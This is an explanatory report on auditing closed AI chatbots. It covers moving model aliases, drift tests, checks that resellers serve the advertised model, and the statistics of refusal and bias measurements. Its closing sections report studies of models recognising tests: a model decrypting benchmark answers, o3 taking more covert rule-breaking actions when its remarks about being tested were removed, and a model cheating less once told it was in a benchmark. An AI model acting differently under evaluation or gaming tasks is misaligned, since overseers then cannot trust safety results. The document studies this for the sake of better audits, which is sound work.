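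The samples were small, with 14 conversations for each model and interface, and the graders agreed only moderately. The team also reached the developer interface through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many AI services, and this may have contributed to the gap. Still, OpenAI offered these developer versions so that people could test how the models behave on its website. An auditor of the phishing chatbot could send all 500 requests through the developer interface, enter a random 100 of them by hand on the website, and report the two refusal rates separately.

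### Aliases and snapshots

An alias is a model name that the company can point to a different version at any time, while a snapshot is a dated version that the company says it will not change. Their names can look similar, as with the alias "GPT-4o" and the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Anthropic tells developers that its aliases "update over time", and Google says that an auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model". DeepSeek has pointed the name deepseek-chat to several successive versions since May 2024.

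Kirgis and colleagues could see how this affects an audit because the benchmark they adapted already had results for the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" from mid-August 2025. In those results, bad behaviour outweighed good behaviour by about ten to one on the same 14 opening prompts. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar margin. ChatGPT-4o's scores were about the same on both dates, so a difference in procedure probably did not cause the reversal. If two auditors had tested the alias on these dates and reported the model only as "ChatGPT-5", their findings would have seemed to contradict each other.

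Abraham and Bucknall checked what nine AI companies disclose about changes to their models. All nine offered model names with a date or other version label. Five documented how customers could stay on one version, and two listed the snapshots their aliases currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to trace a reply to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence and both searched for counterexamples wherever every company scored zero.

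An auditor who reports a version name is relying on the company's claim about which version was running. Setting the temperature to zero makes replies less random but doesn't stop the company from changing the version. With every request, the auditor should record the exact version name requested, any version details returned, the time, the account, the access route and all the settings. If a dispute arises, the company can at least check that record against its own.

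### Changed behaviour and lost capability

The best-known study of how much versions of a model can differ is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. It tested them on 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of these in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. When a well-known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) was added, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-4 also answered 97.6% of opinion survey questions in March but only 22.1% in June.

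Chance explains little of the difference between the March and June versions. Between the two, 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June.

Much of the public argument was about prime numbers, which GPT-4 seemed to have lost the ability to recognise. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a change in a model's behaviour doesn't show that it has lost a capability. A model gets its capabilities mainly from a long and expensive first stage of training. Companies don't repeat that stage, but they often adjust the model's behaviour by fine-tuning. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime, found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and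 the June one nearly always guessed "not prime", and concluded that neither could do the task.

Chen and colleagues' revised study mixed 500 primes with 500 non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. Always guessing "prime" would have scored only 50%, so the March version must have been able to tell some primes from non-primes. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who left out numbers with a factor below 30. About 95% of the non-primes in the range have such a factor. The March version could probably spot easy cases, such as even numbers, but failed on the hard ones. The June version usually gave its answer without any working.

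The programming results support Narayanan and Kapoor more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% of the March programs, so the June version was better at programming. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

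To check a company's claim that its chatbot refuses phishing requests, an auditor needs to know only how the chatbot behaves, and a fall in refusals counts against the claim whatever caused it. But a rise in refusals is not evidence that the model cannot write a convincing phishing email.

### How quickly models disappear

Using a snapshot avoids the problem of moving aliases, but only until the company withdraws it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how soon that happens. They used a language model to pick out model names from the abstracts of biomedical papers published between 2022 and March 2026, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common. These models came up 8,931 times in 5,242 papers, and 78% of the mentions were of commercial closed models. In 42% of all mentions, the model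 had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was in service for 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that cited it appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. OpenAI plans to withdraw the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after about the same time in service. The study probably understates the problem, because it left out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude" and couldn't detect changes to models that remained in service.

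Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined the full text of 74,029 papers on computational linguistics. Since the release of ChatGPT, nearly half have used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 72% of the papers using these companies' models relied on at least one version that the company had deprecated, meaning it had announced the version's withdrawal. For 34%, at least one version had already been shut down, and for 1,348 papers all of them had. Only 14% of model mentions gave an exact snapshot. Where a paper named only a family, such as GPT-4, Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole family, so the totals are approximate.

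A finding doesn't become false when the model it describes is retired, and neither study tried to repeat any experiments. But audits of closed models will also have to be re-run before the models are retired. Access can also end without a scheduled date. Dong and colleagues mention that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026.

### Testing for drift

An auditor can check whether a service has changed by sending it the same prompts on a schedule, storing the replies and comparing them. *ChatLog* (2023) did this early on with ChatGPT, whose score on a reading test fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. The scores then held steady for a while and changed again in the summer, which suggests occasional updates.

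The auditor should collect several batches of replies on the first day and compare them with one another before looking for any change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. The model is the same in every batch, so the average difference between batches should be close to zero, and the spread of the differences shows how much apparent drift can arise by chance.

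Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 200 prompts and it refuses 124 of them, or 62%. Some weeks later, it refuses 102, or 51%. If the two sets of replies are independent, the combined refusal rate is 56.5%, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.565 × 0.435 × 2 ÷ 200), or about five percentage points. The fall of 11 points is therefore 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 2.7% of the time.

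Because the prompts are the same, the auditor can learn more by comparing the replies prompt by prompt. Suppose 30 prompts went from refusal to compliance and eight went the other way. If nothing had changed, the 38 switches should split about evenly, but here *z* = (30 − 8) ÷ √38, or 3.6. If instead 62 prompts had switched one way and 40 the other, the refusal rate would have fallen by the same 11 points, but *z* would be only 2.2. An auditor who stores only the percentages can't tell these cases apart.

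Weekly tests can produce false alarms by chance, as could the 20 occupation comparisons in the hiring audit. With a 5% risk each time, an auditor should expect 2.6 false alarms a year (52 × 0.05) from a service that never changes. A stricter threshold of 0.1% would prevent nearly all of them, but in the simple comparison it would also miss the fall from 62% to 51%. Repeating the test the day after a first alarm is usually better. If the auditor raises a public alarm only when both tests give an alarm at the 5% threshold, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.13 a year, or about one every eight years. The second test needs a different batch of first-day replies for comparison, because an unusual first batch could otherwise cause both alarms.

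An auditor who finds no change should say how large a change the test could have missed. An audit with 200 independent prompts has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 14 percentage points from 62%. It would need around 2,000 prompts to have the same chance of detecting a fall of about four points. Rewording questions adds less statistical power than writing new ones. Kaplan asked 30 questions in six wordings each but based the statistics on the 30 questions, because replies to different wordings of one question tend to agree.

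Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect that something has changed. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or piece of a word), and record the probabilities the model gave the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages. In tests on open-weight models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The team monitored 189 services for more than four months and detected changes in some of them, including nine changes across the 14 services it followed at one hosting company, Fireworks.

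Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter reveal these probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for prompts where the model's most likely next words are almost equally probable, so that a tiny change in the model alters how often each one appears. It cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

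These cheap tests can't show whether a change matters. A new graphics chip could alter their results without affecting any refusals. They work well as a first check. If they detect a change, the auditor can send the 200 refusal prompts to see whether the model's refusals have changed too.

Refusal prompts can show that behaviour changed, but not whether new weights, a new filter or a new system prompt caused the change. They also miss changes on subjects they don't cover and changes for customers whose requests are routed differently. A company that recognises the prompts could keep its replies to them the same while changing other behaviour, so the auditor should hold some prompts in reserve.

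A drift test can also miss changes that appear only when a model's reasoning is switched off. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, raising the share of harmful advice step by step. One of them reasons in writing before it answers. Its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a drift test should cover both settings. The change affected only some kinds of behaviour, so averaging all the questions into one score would also have hidden it. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, and nobody knows how often ordinary updates produce anything similar.

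### Checking that a service runs the model it names

Auditors often access a model through a cloud company or reseller rather than its maker. These firms can save money by storing the weights less precisely (quantisation) or by answering queries with a cheaper model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. It then measures how similar two replies to a prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If *S* is the average similarity, *P* the trusted copy and *Q* the service, the distance between them is

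*D* = *S*(*P*, *P*) + *S*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2 × *S*(*P*, *Q*).

If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources are about as similar as replies from the same source, so *D* is close to zero. To find out how large *D* could be by chance, the auditor pools the replies, splits them randomly into two new groups, recalculates *D*, and repeats this many times.

The test detected the typical alteration 77% of the time, using 25 prompts and about ten replies to each. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 differed detectably from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

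A detectable difference doesn't prove that anyone cheated. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because serving software varies. It also found that the test usually missed quantisation in smaller models. Some of the 11 services may therefore have run the right weights on different software, and some of the other 20 may have altered the weights undetected.

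*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with the first of these problems by comparing a service with many legitimate ways of running the model. A check takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. But the auditor must run their own copy of the claimed model, which is possible only with open weights. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test with the same requirement, in which the auditor ranks one reply from the service against about 100 from a local copy.

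For a closed model, the auditor can compare the reseller's answers with those from the maker's own service. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where cheaper models tend to give different answers. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. With only 16 such comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17%.

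Some resellers serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers and found one whose "GPT-5" appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Resellers can switch suppliers at any time, so the paper recommends repeating a short identity check every day or every few thousand requests. A reseller could also send only some requests to a weaker model, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If the advertised model refuses 86% of phishing requests, and the weaker model refuses 50% and receives one request in ten, the auditor will measure a refusal rate of about 82%, which would not look suspicious. The same paper cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass identity checks.

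An outsider cannot use any of these methods to check whether an AI company's own service runs the version named in its safety report, because only the company has a trusted copy of a closed model. An auditor working inside the company could help check this by storing replies from the version it examined and comparing them with replies from the public service after release. A mismatch might come from a filter or a system prompt rather than a different model, but the company would have to explain it.

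### Why companies change and retire models

Companies have good reasons to keep changing their models. Chauvin and colleagues mention adopting faster software and hardware, responding to new jailbreaks, and improving behaviour. These changes can benefit users a great deal, whereas an old version that stays in service keeps its known faults. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 resisted a jailbreak that had usually worked in March. On the ChatGPT website, ChatGPT-5 scored about a third as high for bad behaviour as ChatGPT-4o, which had drawn public criticism and lawsuits.

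Developers retire models mainly because of cost. Dong and colleagues, citing Anthropic, explain that the cost of keeping models available grows with the number of models served. A rule against updates would therefore be expensive and sometimes dangerous. Auditors need a record of what changed and, for important findings, a way to access the old version.

How much auditors need to know about the version they tested depends on the finding. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers can conclude from closed and open-weight models. Testing a closed model can show that something is possible, and that finding stands even after the model is no longer available. A refusal rate is evidence about future behaviour only if the version stays fixed. To compare two models, researchers must also separate each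 model from its filters and system prompt. Otherwise, they can compare the complete products but can't say why one does better. Studying how a model produces its answers internally requires the weights.

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use open-weight models whenever they can. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) also want psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise how they report their use of language models. This is sound advice for psychologists who use a model as a research tool and can choose another. But an auditor that has promised to examine a closed chatbot can't switch to an open model, and Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models in studies of the harm that products in use may cause.

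### Keeping a tested model available

The remedies differ mainly in what they allow after a model retires and in how far they depend on the company.

| Remedy | What it allows | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | Re-runs until retirement | Fix the filters and serving software |
| Full logs | Reproduction and new scoring at any time | Answer new questions |
| Open-weight model tested alongside | Separating a change of method from a change in the chatbot | Stand in for the closed model |
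| Preserved weights | Later re-runs, if the company agrees | Restore the old filters, system prompt and software |
| Escrow | Later re-runs without the company's goodwill | Prove that the service ran the deposited copy |
| Notice of changes | Timely new tests | Reveal changes the company leaves out |
| Continued access for researchers | Re-runs and new tests after public retirement | Help researchers the company turns away |

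Once auditors have the right to store the replies, they can keep logs and test an open-weight model without further permission. The open-weight model serves as a fixed reference. Suppose the first auditor of the phishing chatbot measures a refusal rate of 86% for the chatbot and 50% for an open-weight model. A year later, a second auditor with its own scoring rule gets 71% for the new version of the chatbot and 36% for the same open-weight model. Because the open-weight model hasn't changed, its 14-point fall must be due to the difference in method, apart from chance. The method probably accounts for most of the chatbot's 15-point fall too, although a stricter rule may not affect both models equally.

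Everything else in the table needs the company's help. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later re-runs possible but doesn't give outsiders a right to them. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that let users choose an exact version, gave them lasting access to old versions and provided trustworthy assurances about both.

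Under escrow, the company would deposit a copy of the model with an independent party, which would let qualified auditors test it under agreed conditions. The deposit should include the system prompt, the filters and the serving software, since the weights alone would not recreate the product. The company could publish a hash of the files on the day of release to show that nobody altered them later. The independent party could run an identity test to show that the public service ran the same files, while both were still available. Frontier models are likely targets for theft, so companies would probably accept escrow only with very strong security, and only for a few versions on which important decisions depend.

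Announcing changes costs much less, and it would also have helped readers of the 2020 Facebook study, during which Meta changed how it ranked posts. It is harder to decide which changes should count. Abraham and Bucknall suggest requiring disclosure or a new evaluation when a model gains certain capabilities, when its behaviour drifts beyond a set limit, or when the company replaces certain components. A company might reasonably withhold the details of a new filter so that attackers can't use them, but it could still announce the change and its date so that auditors know when to test again. Outsiders will have to do some checking themselves, but six of the nine companies in the study restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses in their terms of service, which may discourage independent tests.

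Auditors can also report what will still be available after the model is retired. Dong and colleagues want every paper that uses a hosted model to give the model's scheduled retirement date and a plan for afterwards. Authors can plan to release the raw replies, or they can name an open-weight substitute and give its results. If they can do neither, they should state that exact replication will be impossible.

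## Measuring behaviour that varies from run to run

An auditor who knows exactly which version of a model is running can still get different answers to the same request. The phishing auditor counted 430 refusals in 500 requests, but might have counted 421 an hour later, and a stricter grader might have counted 390 in the original replies. Readers need to know how much the reported figure could have varied for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's willingness to help fraudsters.

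### Where the variation comes from

Setting a chatbot's temperature to zero makes its replies less random, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing this to get repeatable results, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the scores less informative. For example, a chatbot that writes a phishing email one time in ten when asked might refuse every time at temperature zero. The auditor would then record the reply as safe, even though about one in ten attempts would succeed at the chatbot's usual temperature.

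Replies can differ even at temperature zero. One reason is that companies process requests in batches, which can affect the output, according to *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites tests at temperature zero in which accuracy had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

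The auditor's own choices add more variation. Messing cites one study in which formatting alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. In another, small changes to the order of the answer options moved models by up to eight places in the rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When a second model grades the replies, the result also depends on which grader the auditor picks.

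Messing had three AI graders judge the safety of 141 replies from four chatbots to find out which choices matter most. Differences in how strict the graders were accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5% on its own. On MMLU, which has an answer key instead of graders, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. An auditor therefore can't assume that the largest source of error in one test will be the largest in another, and Messing recommends a small pilot that varies several possible sources of error at once.

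### What averages out

Leaving out interactions, such as a grader that is strict only about certain topics, Messing's formula for the variance of an average score is

Var = σ²(requests) ÷ *N* + σ²(wordings) ÷ *V* + σ²(graders) ÷ *M* + σ²(chance) ÷ (*N* × *V* × *M* × *R*),

where *N* is the number of requests, *V* the number of wordings, *M* the number of graders and *R* the number of times the auditor repeats each request. Repeats appear only in the last term, so they reduce only the variation due to chance.

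Suppose plausible graders differ from one another with a standard deviation of four points. With 500 phishing requests and one grader, the standard error is about 4.3 points, whereas the choice of requests alone would give an error of 1.6. Sending 50,000 requests would reduce the total only to 4.0 points, but using three graders on the original 500 would reduce it to 2.8. An auditor who counted only the requests would report an error of 0.16 points for the larger test, making it look ten times as precise as the smaller one when it is only slightly more precise. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

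| Source of variation | What averages it out | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | More replies, to the same requests or to new ones | Temperature zero, which can hide it |
| Load on the company's computers | Spreading the requests over several days | Repeats sent within the same minute |
| Choice of requests | More requests, written independently | Repeating the same ones |
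| Wording and order of options | More wordings and orders | More requests in a single wording |
| Choice of grader | More graders | More replies for the same grader |

Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that every grader makes. It also doesn't remove a fault in how the company serves the model, such as storing the weights at too low a precision, if the fault lasts throughout the test.

### Margins of error

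If *n* independent requests give a proportion *p*, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

For 430 refusals in 500 requests this is 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 83% to 89%.

That interval describes the chatbot's refusal rate for requests like these 500. The rate for these 500 alone can be estimated with a smaller error. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, summarises guidance by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), who call the first rate generalized accuracy and the second benchmark accuracy. If the chatbot always refuses 400 of the requests, never refuses 40 and refuses the other 60 half the time, the standard error for these 500 is only 0.8 points. An auditor checking whether a re-run matches should use the smaller error, and one making a claim about phishing requests in general should use the larger.

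### A worked comparison of two names

An auditor of the hiring assistant compares two names, A and B, by sending the same 500 résumés under each. The assistant recommends 220 résumés under both names, 220 under neither, 40 only under name A and 20 only under name B. Name A therefore gets 260 recommendations (52%) and name B gets 240 (48%), a gap of four percentage points.

Treating these as two separate samples, the auditor would combine their errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which gives 3.2 points. The gap would be only 1.3 standard errors (*z* = 1.3), well within the range of chance. But most of that error comes from differences between résumés, and both names had the same résumés. The auditor should score each pair +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise, and use

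SE(paired) = √(Var(*d*) ÷ *n*),

where *d* is the score of a pair. Here the variance is 60 ÷ 500 − 0.04², or 0.118, and the standard error is 1.5 points. Now *z* is 2.6, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the 500 résumés are independent. Suppose the auditor wrote 25 templates and made 20 versions of each by changing dates and employers. If the assistant treats the names differently on one version of a template, it may tend to do so on the others, and 20 versions then carry less information than 20 separate résumés. Miller gives a general formula for items that come in groups:

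SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1 ÷ *n*²) × Σ(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)(*dⱼ* − *d̄*)),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items from the same group, and *d̄* is the average score. When all groups have *m* items and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, this simplifies to

SE(clustered) = SE × √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With 20 versions per template and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is √1.95, or 1.4. The standard error rises to 2.1 points and *z* falls to 1.9. The 500 résumés provide about as much information as 256 independent ones. Correlations in real tests can increase the standard error more. Miller found that clustering tripled it on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test.

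An honest report of the hiring test would give the gap as four points in favour of name A, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 8.4, and would list the number of templates beside the number of résumés. (With only 25 templates, the interval extends 2.06 standard errors either way instead of 1.96.) Under the plan described earlier, an adverse finding requires a gap of at least three points and an interval that excludes zero, so this result is inconclusive. The unclustered analysis would have led to an adverse finding on the same data. The company can't fairly present the result as evidence that the assistant treats the two names equally, because the data don't rule out a gap of eight points. The plan should specify the analysis, since the choice changes the finding here.

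The auditor could get a more precise estimate by collecting more replies or writing more templates. Suppose, as in the earlier plan, that two replies to an identical application disagree 10% of the time. Collecting five replies for every résumé and name, or 5,000 in all, would cut the standard error from 2.1 points to about 1.7. Spreading the original 500 résumés over 100 templates, with five versions of each, would have the same effect without any extra requests.

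The number of independent pairs needed to detect a gap of δ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(*d*) ÷ δ².

For a gap of four points, this gives about 580 résumés. If the résumés come in groups of 20 with the same correlation, the auditor needs about 1,130, or 57 templates, so the test with 25 templates was too small. Repeats help more when a test has few questions and the answers vary a lot. In one of Miller's examples, a comparison of two models on 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten.

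None of this arithmetic is new, and programs such as *evalci* (2026) do the paired and clustered calculations automatically.

### Failures too rare to appear

The formula for the standard error of a proportion is unsuitable when the auditor sees no failures, because it gives zero. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3 ÷ *n*. After 500 requests without a phishing email, the failure rate could still be 0.6%, or 60 emails a day for a service that gets 10,000 such requests. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests without a failure. If there is one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

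Clustering is especially harmful here. If the 500 requests come from 25 templates, and every version of a template gets the same treatment, the auditor has in effect run only 25 trials, and the bound is about 11%. Grading errors also loosen the bound. With 500 independent requests, a grader that misses one failure in five raises it from 0.6% to 0.75%. Kaplan cites a method by Feng and colleagues that accounts for an imperfect AI grader when certifying that a failure rate is below a set tolerance.

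The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, sent once each, but a fraudster can resend a refused request. If a chatbot refuses a certain request 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time. The network warns that a test measures different things depending on how the evaluator combines repeated trials, for example by averaging them or by counting any success. For misuse by a persistent attacker, the share of requests that succeed at least once in ten attempts is usually more relevant.

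### Checking graders and varying the wording

The network calls on evaluators to check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. Reporting how often the grader and people agree isn't enough, because the errors may mostly go one way. Suppose an AI grader labels 430 of the 500 phishing replies as refusals and 70 as failures. People then read a random 100 of the labelled refusals and all 70 labelled failures. They find that eight of the 100 contain a usable phishing email after a stern opening, and seven of the 70 are really refusals. The estimated number of true refusals is 430 × 0.92 + 7, or about 403 (81%).

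The grader in this example agrees with people about 92% of the time but overstates the refusal rate by more than five points. The 95% interval, which allows for the small number of replies that people read, runs from about 75% to 86%. The network suggests a general version of this correction, prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human labels with many automated ones. People make mistakes too, so at least two should grade some of the same replies without seeing each other's grades.

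Messing estimated that using three prompts and three AI graders on the safety test, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Varying the wording matters because users don't all write alike. Researchers at Princeton University, in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), report that AI agents often cope well with technical faults such as a service that times out, but fail when someone phrases the same instruction differently. If an auditor tests three wordings of the employer's instructions and finds gaps of two, four and six points, the average gap is four points, but with only three wordings, the 95% interval for wordings in general runs from −1 to 9. The auditor can report the average for these three with more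 confidence, but a claim about how employers in general would fare needs more wordings, preferably written by employers.

An average can also hide how a model fails. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might fail the same 30% every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. In the first case, users can learn which tasks not to give it. Keller and colleagues separate these patterns with a statistical model that estimates how much results vary between questions and how much they vary between repeated answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, but their answers to the same question were more consistent for the tables. This statistical model needs more assumptions than a simple average, but it often gives narrower uncertainty intervals.

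### Whether the test measures what it names

An audit can measure a gap precisely and still misidentify its cause. In the hiring test, a name may suggest an applicant's age or social class as well as race, so a gap between names A and B might have little to do with race. The auditor can address this by asking people what they infer from each name, choosing names that differ mainly in the race they suggest, and using many of them. The earlier plan uses 40 names of each kind for this reason. A test of two names can't support a claim about racial bias, even if *z* is 10.

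The network recommends that once evaluators have defined what they want to measure, they state what the definition leaves out, measure its parts separately, and explain how the tasks relate to real use. It also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. For the phishing chatbot, a machine can easily count replies that contain an apology. It is much harder to score whether an email would fool anyone, which is closer to what the public cares about.

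Difficulty labels on existing tests need checking too. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between a question's labelled difficulty and its difficulty for 22 language models. A claim that a model "solves expert-level problems" might therefore rest on questions that are not hard for language models.

Sometimes a model finds a way to score well without using the skill under test. BrowseComp is a public test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Its score in those cases reflects ingenuity rather than skill at searching.

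### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running the test more times won't show how it behaves elsewhere. More runs also wouldn't reveal the extra caution that Transluce found towards people who appear to work for AI companies.

Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from 746 conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The real transcripts came from public sources and may differ from a company's actual traffic. The results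 also depend on models answering honestly, and they don't show that models think about tests unprompted.

Evidence on how often models recognise tests varies with the test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within months. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found recognition rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. An auditor therefore has to measure recognition in its own test rather than rely on a rate from another.

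A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its output. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview, which found internal signs of unspoken recognition in 6.5% of cases and explicit statements of suspicion in only 0.8%.

The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from experiments that alter this recognition directly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Removing the model's remarks about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar finding by Anthropic from 2025,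 that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention tests made it misbehave more in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that invites cheating. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7% in the newer version, Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

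Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

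These findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have been responding to the test's purpose as much as to being tested. If so, an auditor can't assume that a model always behaves better when it recognises a test. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would obey when working for a customer. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison with real use because only the company has those records.

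Companies don't always publish what auditors need to judge how evaluation awareness affects results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's graders concluded from the model's internal states that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so readers don't know which way to adjust the results.

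### What auditors need in response

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume that models always recognise tests and that this materially affects every black-box result. It wants outside evaluators to have, at a minimum, the model's unedited reasoning, its activations, versions with weaker safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it. Some companies can reduce the internal signals associated with being tested, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Apollo says they should generally get the same access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

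The case for equal access is strong because outsiders can't check a company's claim about unspoken recognition of tests without seeing inside the model. The assumption about black-box results goes further than the evidence. Fable 5.1 barely reacted to the extra line, and OpenAI's models didn't react significantly to being told they were in a test. Apollo also evaluates models for AI companies and would benefit from better access. Turning down an internal signal may disturb other behaviour, so an auditor who uses this control should also turn down an unrelated signal by the same amount and check whether the results change as much.

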